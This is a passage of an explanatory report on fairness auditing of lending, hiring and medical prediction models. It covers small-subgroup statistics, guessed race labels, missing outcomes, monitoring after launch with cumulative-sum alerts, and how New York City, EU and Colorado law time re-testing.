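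Less severe corrections exist. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, resample the test data many times to estimate how much the results for all subgroups vary together, then set limits that hold for every subgroup at once. Their method can flag some subgroups and certify others as adequately served, even when there are infinitely many. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* uses a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the groups it flags. In its simulation of 1,000 people in 26 groups, about 38 in each, its test detected more violations than a standard t-test with the same correction, especially when the data were skewed. Neither method can make up for how little data a subgroup of five people provides.

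Reporting only the largest gap creates the opposite error. If 20 groups have 50 repayers each and the actual false positive rate is 20% in every group, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 21 percentage points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that common summary measures exaggerate gaps in this way. It also warns against the usual fix of leaving out small groups, which removes the people most likely to have been overlooked already.

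### Group membership that nobody recorded

A lender can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to each one. US rules generally bar lenders from recording an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so regulators and companies often guess it. A common method picks the most likely group based on how frequent the person's name is in each racial group and how many members of each group live in the area.

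In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a method of labelling people by race on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as White. About 22% of the people it labelled Black were White.

The researchers then assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. Premiums averaged $2.66 higher for voters who reported being Black than for those who reported being White. Mislabelling alone would shrink that gap to $1.71. If each voter had the average premium for their reported race, the people labelled Black would average $2.08 above the true White average, and the people labelled White would average $0.37 above it.

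The gap measured with guessed race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The guesses depend partly on address, so the method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums also vary by area. The data exaggerate the link between guessed race and premiums, because within an age and sex band, premiums differed only by place. But lending and health outcomes also vary by neighbourhood, and a tester with only guessed labels can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

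If the labelling errors were unrelated to the model's errors, mislabelling at North Carolina's rates would make a six-point gap in false positive rates look like about four points. The lender would then need more than twice as many people to detect the gap, and the larger sample would not remove the distortion. In simulations for *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), more data reduced the random error in a group's measured rate of missed cases but did not change the bias from guessing who belonged to the group. Random error was still the bigger problem in most scenarios, and it probably always will be for groups that make up less than 1% of a sample.

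Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's reported race and run the comparison without showing the company anyone's race. That would avoid having to guess race, though the comparison would still leave out people who decline to answer.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose the lender rejects flagged applicants instead of only delaying them. It then has repayment data only for applicants the model did not flag. If it calculates false positive rates from the loans it made, the rate is zero in every group, because none of those borrowers was flagged.

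Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove the matching result for equal opportunity. Among qualified people whom the lender accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% in each group, so the measured gap between groups is always zero, whatever the real gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that pretrial tools have the same missing data, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done on bail.

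A lender can at least calculate the range of error rates that its missing outcomes allow. Say it rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 720 of the other 800 repay. If none of the 200 would have repaid, the false positive rate is zero. If all of them would have, the rate is 200 of the 920 who would repay, or 22%. If two groups both have these figures, the gap between their false positive rates could be anywhere from zero to 22 points in either direction. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this reasoning to accuracy and fairness together, checking a model against every pattern of missing outcomes that the data allow.

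Many developers instead fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. This can hide a gap even if that model is equally wrong about both groups. Suppose the lender rejects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and the second model underestimates the repayment rate among rejected applicants by ten percentage points in each group. Some wrongful rejections then look correct, which adds five points to the measured accuracy of the lender's decisions about A (0.5 × 10) but only two points for B (0.2 × 10). If those decisions are actually three points less accurate for A, the test shows no difference.

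Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance if the measured gap and the distortion from filling in missing outcomes are each less than half that tolerance (the condition is stricter for equal opportunity). To estimate the distortion, their method has the lender accept some applicants it would otherwise reject, and gives more weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones. This works only if some accepted people do resemble them. A lender that has never approved anyone without a credit record has no evidence about how such people repay, and would have to lend to a few at random to get it.

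### Tests of the audits themselves

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN* that when a developer's audit finds no disparity, there are three possible explanations: none exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small to show one. They tested this on invented patients because they could not have known for certain which disparities existed among real ones. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, three times over, with 15 characteristics such as race, insurance and housing, and planted disparities in the data.

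A test can miss a large gap when a subgroup is small. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 sick patients, too few to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the measured gap was smaller than the audit's estimate of the smallest gap it could reliably detect. But several of these gaps were significant for every disease, so the estimate seems too pessimistic, perhaps because the significance test pooled three sets of patients.

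Roy and colleagues tested what happens when a fairness diagnostic examines the wrong features. The diagnostic alters features suspected of standing in for disadvantage and measures how much the model's predictions change. With the right features and a single cause of disparity, it was correct in all 144 cases. They then planted a disparity caused by the model and gave the diagnostic unrelated features. It returned "no material disparity" in 36 of 48 runs and a diagnosis of faulty outcome labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output distinguished these results from correct ones. The patients were synthetic, so the figures do not show how often real audits fail this way.

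Audits can also be unstable when no demographic labels are missing. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used Ding and colleagues' census tasks to simulate an audit that compares five training methods and recommends one. Across 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, he hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training methods but kept them for the evaluation. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, 53.8% of the time, when he reran the audit with every label present and a different seed. The reruns also drew different records, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but an audit that often changes its recommendation on a rerun is weak evidence for any one method.

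Tomar found a similar problem with subgroup results. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, results for combinations of race and sex got worse in 69.9% of cases. But two runs of the unadjusted model that differed only in their random seeds showed the same pattern 55.0% of the time, so most of the apparent harm was noise.

### A model that wins in every group and loses overall

Developers often choose between models by AUROC (called AUC in the medical studies), which measures how often a model scores someone with the outcome above someone without it. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove that it isn't safe to choose a model just because it has the higher AUROC in every group.

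In the paper's example, half of each group has the outcome. Model 1 ranks people perfectly within each group, but it scores everyone in group 3 above everyone in group 2, and everyone in group 2 above everyone in group 1. Model 2 is mediocre in the same way everywhere.

| Population | AUROC, model 1 | AUROC, model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Equal mix of any two groups | 0.75 | 0.71 |
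| Equal mix of all three groups | 0.67 | 0.71 |

AUROC also compares people from different groups, and model 1 ranks those pairs correctly only half the time. A more mixed population has more of these pairs. Model 1 has the higher AUROC in every single group and every mix of two, but model 2 would have the higher AUROC at a hospital that serves all three groups equally.

To see whether this happens outside a proof, Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers from a language model on four sets of questions. They compared 35 methods of scoring how likely an answer was to be wrong, in 595 pairs. In one half of the data, one method beat the other on all four sets in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs the other method won on some mix of the sets. All 66 reversals disappeared when they replaced the scores with ranks within each set. But ranking people within their own group also discards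 real differences in risk between groups that a hospital may need to know about.

This study compared accuracy, not fairness, and its groups were sets of questions. The reversals also depended on how the researchers judged an answer correct. Of the 62 reversals they had found in the other half of the data, only 13 remained under all three definitions they tried. The study is therefore good evidence that such reversals can occur, but a poor basis for estimating how often they would occur among patients or borrowers.

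### Searching for subgroups

Software can search for subgroups that the tester did not specify. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing that does not require the tester to choose age bands in advance.

1. It sorts people by age and finds each person's prediction error, keeping track of whether the prediction was too high or too low.
2. It subtracts the average error and keeps a running total. If errors don't depend on age, the total stays near zero.
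3. If predictions become too high from age 60, say, the total drifts away from zero until 60 and then returns. When the furthest point is too far away to be chance, the method splits the sample there.
4. It repeats the search within each part, using every recorded attribute.

A second version of the test looks for ages at which errors become more scattered. In Debelak's simulations, the method kept false alarms at a satisfactory level and detected more real differences than a version based on shuffling the data.

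However, a search that splits on one attribute at a time can miss errors that depend on a combination of attributes. The model in Kearns and colleagues' example selects only Black men and white women. Its average error is the same for both races and both sexes, so the search would not make the first split.

The attribute that matters may be a condition such as lighting rather than a trait of the people being classified. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited models that classify gender from photographs, combining race and age with lighting and image quality. Accuracy for the worst combination was 26 points below the overall figure, and comparisons by demographic group alone had not revealed gaps of this kind. The worst result among many small groups tends to overstate the true gap somewhat, even with the minimum group size they imposed. Still, a company could create a gap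 by installing such a system at a badly lit entrance, even if the mix of people stayed the same.

A subgroup search covers only the attributes in the data. The tester should use fresh records to confirm anything it finds, because a subgroup may rank worst in one sample by chance. To apply the result to a future population, the tester must also assume that the subgroup's members will resemble its current members after it grows.

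### Testing a range of populations

If the lender does not know how old its future applicants will be, it can calculate the gap for every age mix it considers possible. In the age example, the gap will be between −2 and +6 points if between 40% and 80% of A's repayers are older. The lender only has to check the two ends of the range because the rate changes linearly with that share. Shifty uses the same kind of reweighting while it trains a model.

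AUROC doesn't change in a straight line as the mix of groups changes, so the reversal in the three-group example appears only in the middle of the range. Movahhedrad and colleagues built an audit that searches all the mixes a tester allows. It returns a proof that one model wins on every mix, a mix where that model loses, or "unresolved". They tried it on methods for predicting an image classifier's mistakes on distorted pictures. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one method won in all four families of distortion, and the audit proved that each of these wins held for every mix of the four. With 15 separate types of distortion instead of four families, one method won on every type in 14 comparisons. The audit proved that ten of these wins held for every mix, found a losing mix for one, and could not decide the other three.

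The tester has to justify the allowed range with evidence from outside the test data, such as a marketing plan or a census forecast. Choosing a convenient range after seeing the results makes the proof worthless. Like Shifty's guarantee, the proof also holds only if the mix of people within each group stays the same.

The certificate from Ehyaei and colleagues allows for changed features but not for changed group shares or base rates. It also assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct, which would not hold if race were guessed or outcomes were missing. When Ehyaei and colleagues kept a model fixed and repeatedly drew 1,000 records from standard data sets, the measured unfairness varied widely between draws. This is another reason to test a range, and even a tester who expects no change in the population should allow for that much variation.

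### A trial run on current applicants

An organisation can also run a model silently on current applicants while staff still make the decisions. This requires no forecast of who will apply, and it would reveal changes in applicants' ages, in their credit files or in record-keeping since the test data were collected.

The obstacle is again the small number of people. A lender with 1,000 applications a month gets 50 from a subgroup that makes up 5% of applicants. If 90% of those 50 would repay, the lender needs about 17 months to collect 770 repayers, and longer to find out whether they repay. By then its customers may have changed again. Staff will also have turned some applicants away, and the lender won't learn whether they would have repaid unless it approves a random few of them.

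A silent trial assumes that next year's applicants will resemble this year's and that using the model will not affect who applies. It can't test the second assumption because the model has not yet delayed or rejected any applicants.

### A short list or an exhaustive search

Given these limits, a tester does better with a short list of comparisons written down in advance. The lender that plans to sell through a pensioners' association already knows which subgroup will grow. It can commit to comparing the false positive rates of women and men over 60, state the tolerance, and calculate the overall gap for a population in which 60% of the women are over 60. Detecting a six-point gap takes 770 repayers in each subgroup, or 1,310 if the lender names ten comparisons. A failure is then easy to interpret, and the lender cannot search for a version of the test that its model passes.

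A short list of comparisons can find only failures that someone thought to test for, and the worst failures may not be among them. But at realistic sample sizes, an exhaustive search will also miss failures in most small subgroups, and its long list of tests makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is. It seems better to use a search to suggest comparisons for the next round of data than to treat finding no failures as a pass.

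Whichever approach testers take, their report has to show what the audit could detect. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result, and choosing and justifying the suspect features before the audit starts. Tomar proposes a nine-item disclosure that includes the methods compared and how much the results change on a plain rerun.

For subgroups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends recording the result as "unresolved" and instead examining which features the model uses, how those features relate to group membership, and what staff do with the output. The lender can see that its model penalises short credit records, and that many older women have one, without a sample of 15,000 repayers.

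## Monitoring after launch and the rules on when to test again

After launch, the organisation gets a new sample of people every month and can keep measuring the fairness gap. When the gap widens in one month's figures, the organisation has to decide whether the change is real or due to chance.

Monitoring starts with choosing a window, the period each measurement covers. Suppose a lender learns the outcomes of 400 repayers in group A and 400 in group B each month, and the model wrongly flags 20% of each group. With a one-month window, the measured gap between the groups' error rates has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. A three-month window cuts the margin to 3.2 points, but the lender waits longer for each figure, and that figure averages any change in the third month with the two months before it.

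If the lender tests for a significant gap every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the true gap stays at zero.

### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor combines evidence from successive windows. Suppose the lender tolerates a gap of two points against A and allows one more point of slack.

1. Each month it measures A's false positive rate minus B's.
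2. It subtracts three points, the tolerance plus the slack.
3. It adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative.
4. It raises an alert when the total passes a limit, here six points.

In this example, the age mix of A's repayers changes at the start of month 4. From then on 80% are older, and the true gap is six points, as in the earlier age example.

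| Month | Measured gap | Gap minus 3 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 (alert) |

No single month's data is enough to show that the gap exceeds two points. Even in month 5, the confidence interval extends down to about one point. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool, checks each window separately and sends an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. With an allowed range of up to two points, such a rule would have raised no alert in these six months.

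The limit sets the lender's trade-off between false alarms and delay. These averages come from a standard approximation for the same 400 repayers per group.

| Alert limit | Months between false alarms if the true gap is 2 points | Months to detect a gap of 4 points | Months to detect a gap of 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 points | 28 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 points | 164 | 11 | 5 |

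Both columns are worse for small subgroups. If the lender compares two subgroups with 20 repayers each per month, it needs 20 months to collect data on as many repayers as it had in one month with the larger groups. At the same false-alarm rate per window, the lender would need more than four years on average to detect a six-point gap.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a monitor of this kind in simulation on 21 models whose thresholds had been adjusted for demographic parity. The monitor allowed a gap of 0.1 plus 0.01 of slack, and alerted when the accumulated excess passed 0.1. It flagged nine models within two steps because the adjustment had never brought their gaps under 0.1. It flagged five others seven or eight steps after their gaps began to grow. The remaining seven never triggered an alert, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about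 0.13. That gap was above the allowed level, but it added at most about 0.02 to the total at each step, and the simulation ended before the total reached 0.1. Because the paper simulated every shift, its results don't measure how often real models regress.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

In the example, the lender knew at once who would repay. If loans run for a year, however, the lender will not have the figures for month 6 until month 18. It also learns of defaults before repayments, so it can estimate its true positive rates sooner than its false positive rates. The few people who repay early may not resemble the rest.

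Missing outcomes can hide a gap completely. Suppose 100 people in group A are repayers, and 80 of them are older. The model wrongly flags 24 of the older people and two of the younger ones, so the true rate of wrong flags is 26%. If eight of the flagged older applicants get tired of waiting and borrow elsewhere, the lender sees 18 wrong flags among 92 repayers, or 19.6%. Group B's rate is 20%, so the monitor shows no gap to group A's disadvantage. Waiting longer would not correct this.

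Monitoring is also difficult in hospitals because a good warning can prevent the outcome it predicted. When a flagged patient gets help and stays well, the flag looks wrong. If the help works better for one group, that group will seem to have more wrong flags. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, list this among the problems for which health systems lack guidance.

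They also describe a sudden change whose cause was easy to find. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a model to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was only 22. Without that breakdown, staff could have concluded that the model had deteriorated and retrained it unnecessarily.

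Even when the cause of a change in fairness is clear, hospitals have little guidance on what to do next. Davis, Walsh and Matheny call for rules on when such a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool. If a hospital licenses its model from a company, the contract may forbid the hospital from adjusting the model.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

Organisations often update a model to reduce a fairness gap, then compare the gap before and after. Suppose the lender's gap is six points in spring, when 80% of A's repayers are older. It installs a new model in July, and the gap falls to three points. But by July only 60% of A's repayers are older. The old model would have wrongly flagged 22% of A's repayers that month, a gap of two points, so the gap is one point wider than it would have been without the update.

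A population change by itself can look like an effect of a model update. Keeping the old model and running it alongside the new one on the same people prevents this. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliable such paired comparisons are. For each of ten reporting periods, they subtracted the size of the old model's gap from the size of the new model's, then averaged the differences.

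They tested the method on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true change. In one setting, they took 20 histories of regularly updated models and audited each 100 times, with 1,250 people per period. They declared a reduction only if an audit's whole 95% interval lay below −0.5 points, and an increase only if it lay entirely above +0.5. They computed the intervals in three ways, all of which resample the audit data many times to estimate uncertainty. The table shows the results for true positive rates.

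| Type of interval | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

With 12,500 people per audit, the most cautious of these methods reached no conclusion 96% of the time. The basic interval uses the same resamples as the percentile interval and has the same width, but covers a different range of values. It gave almost five times as many correct conclusions and 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of its 43 errors were conclusions that the update had reduced the gap when it had not. The ranking of the methods differed in other settings, so the study does not identify a best one, but it shows that an organisation should not choose a method for giving more definite answers.

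Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the size of a gap without its direction. Even if two groups have equal rates, chance will produce a small gap in one direction or the other, and because sizes are never negative, these gaps don't average out to zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the true gap is zero under the old model and five points under the new one. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's measured gap averages two points, so the update appears to add only about three. Adding more periods narrows the interval around this estimate but doesn't correct it, because every period has the same bias. Larger samples within each period reduce the bias.

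The comparison also depends on whom the sample represents. In census data on employment from 29 states, updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally. When the same predictions were weighted by the number of people each record represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both weightings, so the smaller gap was not an improvement for them. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the gap. Their method needs further assumptions if outcomes arrive late or if the model's decisions affect which outcomes are observed.

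### What the law requires

Few of these choices appear in legislation. The table compares how three laws treat the parts of a fairness criterion that a tester has to decide.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Ratio of selection rates, or of rates of scoring above the median | Open | Open |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | No list for testing | Age, sex, race, disability and others |
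| Tolerance | Open | Open | Open |
| Reference population | Past candidates, possibly at other employers | People the system is intended for | Open |
| When to test again | Every year | After a substantial modification of the system | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Does a population change alone require a new test? | No | No | No |

### New York City's yearly audit

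New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the test. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. The ratio is a form of demographic parity, so the auditor doesn't need to know which candidates would have done the job well. The test does not cover age, so it would have missed the lender's problem with older women.

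The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 candidates. The lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. Local Law 144 has no pass mark. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

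The audit normally has to use records from real use of the tool, and the auditor may not guess candidates' race or sex. But the records can come from several employers, which need not hire for similar jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose the pool has 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and one employer supplies 100 of each. That employer selects 50 men and 25 women, so its selection rate for women is half its rate for men, a ratio of 0.5. If the other employers select half of their men and half of their women, the published ratio is 0.995.

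If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, though DCWP has not defined "statistically significant". In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that some of these test data were scores from a random number generator. They collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An earlier search, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found even fewer audits. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

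Yearly retesting has also been weak in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, in which case they could not have detected a change in applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was missing. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law at the time. The city may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP, including on algorithmic decisions, and to list their automated hiring tools.

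### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 10 comes closest to fixing a reference population. It requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and to reflect the place and setting of that use. This would give a regulator grounds to question a model tested on young borrowers and sold for use with pensioners. But the Act does not specify a fairness measure or set a maximum acceptable gap.

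Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that many providers carry out themselves. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A lender whose customers become older on average has not modified its model, so it does not need a new assessment unless using the model for these customers falls outside the purpose the provider declared.

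Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and collect performance data throughout each system's life. A provider could detect a growing fairness gap this way. However, as Liu points out, the article does not specify what should trigger a review. A provider could collect the right data for years without having to compare groups.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

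### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required an impact assessment when an organisation first used a high-risk system, then every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Its definition of discrimination included age, but it let the organisation choose how to measure discrimination. A yearly assessment on recent applicants might have caught the lender's problem, but up to 12 months after it began.

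In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Liu, it drops the impact assessment and the duty to manage risks, and relies instead on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. These measures may help an applicant whom the model has wrongly flagged. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot tell that the model wrongly flags older women more often than other people.

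### Tests triggered by a change in population

Liu argues that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to fixed dates, because fairness in Cook County's southern suburbs changed substantially between updates. Court settlements have the same weakness as the laws, because the timing of the reviews they require doesn't depend on who is being scored. Under a 2024 settlement, the tenant-screening company SafeRent must have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. A 2022 settlement required Meta to report to an independent reviewer every four months, which is often enough to catch many changes.

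A trigger based on population can also respond much sooner than one based on errors. In the age example, the lender knows the model's error rates for A's younger and older repayers. If both age bands repay equally often, the lender can forecast the gap from applicants' ages on the day they apply, without waiting a year for outcomes. The forecast gap exceeds two points when more than 60% of A's applicants are older. With 400 applicants, uncertainty about the age mix adds only about one point either way to the forecast, compared with 5.5 points when the lender counts errors directly. The forecast is only as accurate as the original error rates, so it should prompt a new test, not replace one.

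Such a trigger will sometimes cause needless tests, for example if the age mix changes but the model treats all ages alike. The lender can avoid many of them by watching only characteristics for which the original test found different error rates. The lender would still miss changes in a characteristic it never recorded, or in the link between features and outcomes, as happened with house prices in Cook County.

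A lack of resources is a more serious objection for small organisations. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that small health systems may lack both the data to tell drift from noise and the staff to act on it. They suggest that these systems could pool their monitoring. That would reduce the resources each one needs, but pooled results could hide a problem at one hospital, just as pooled audits can hide one employer's results in New York.

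Continuous monitoring raises a privacy objection because it involves collecting group membership every month, which is intrusive for characteristics such as race or health. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows providers to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A rule that triggers a new test when the population changes requires only monthly totals by group, which is less information than a full test requires. The organisation would need to link group membership to individual decisions and outcomes only after a new test was triggered.

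These objections apply more strongly to continuous full audits than to a yearly test with a simple trigger for testing sooner. Before launch, the lender could write down which groups' shares it will monitor and what level would prompt an early test. In the case of the pensioners' association, it could have set a limit on the share of women over 60 that would have been exceeded in the first month.
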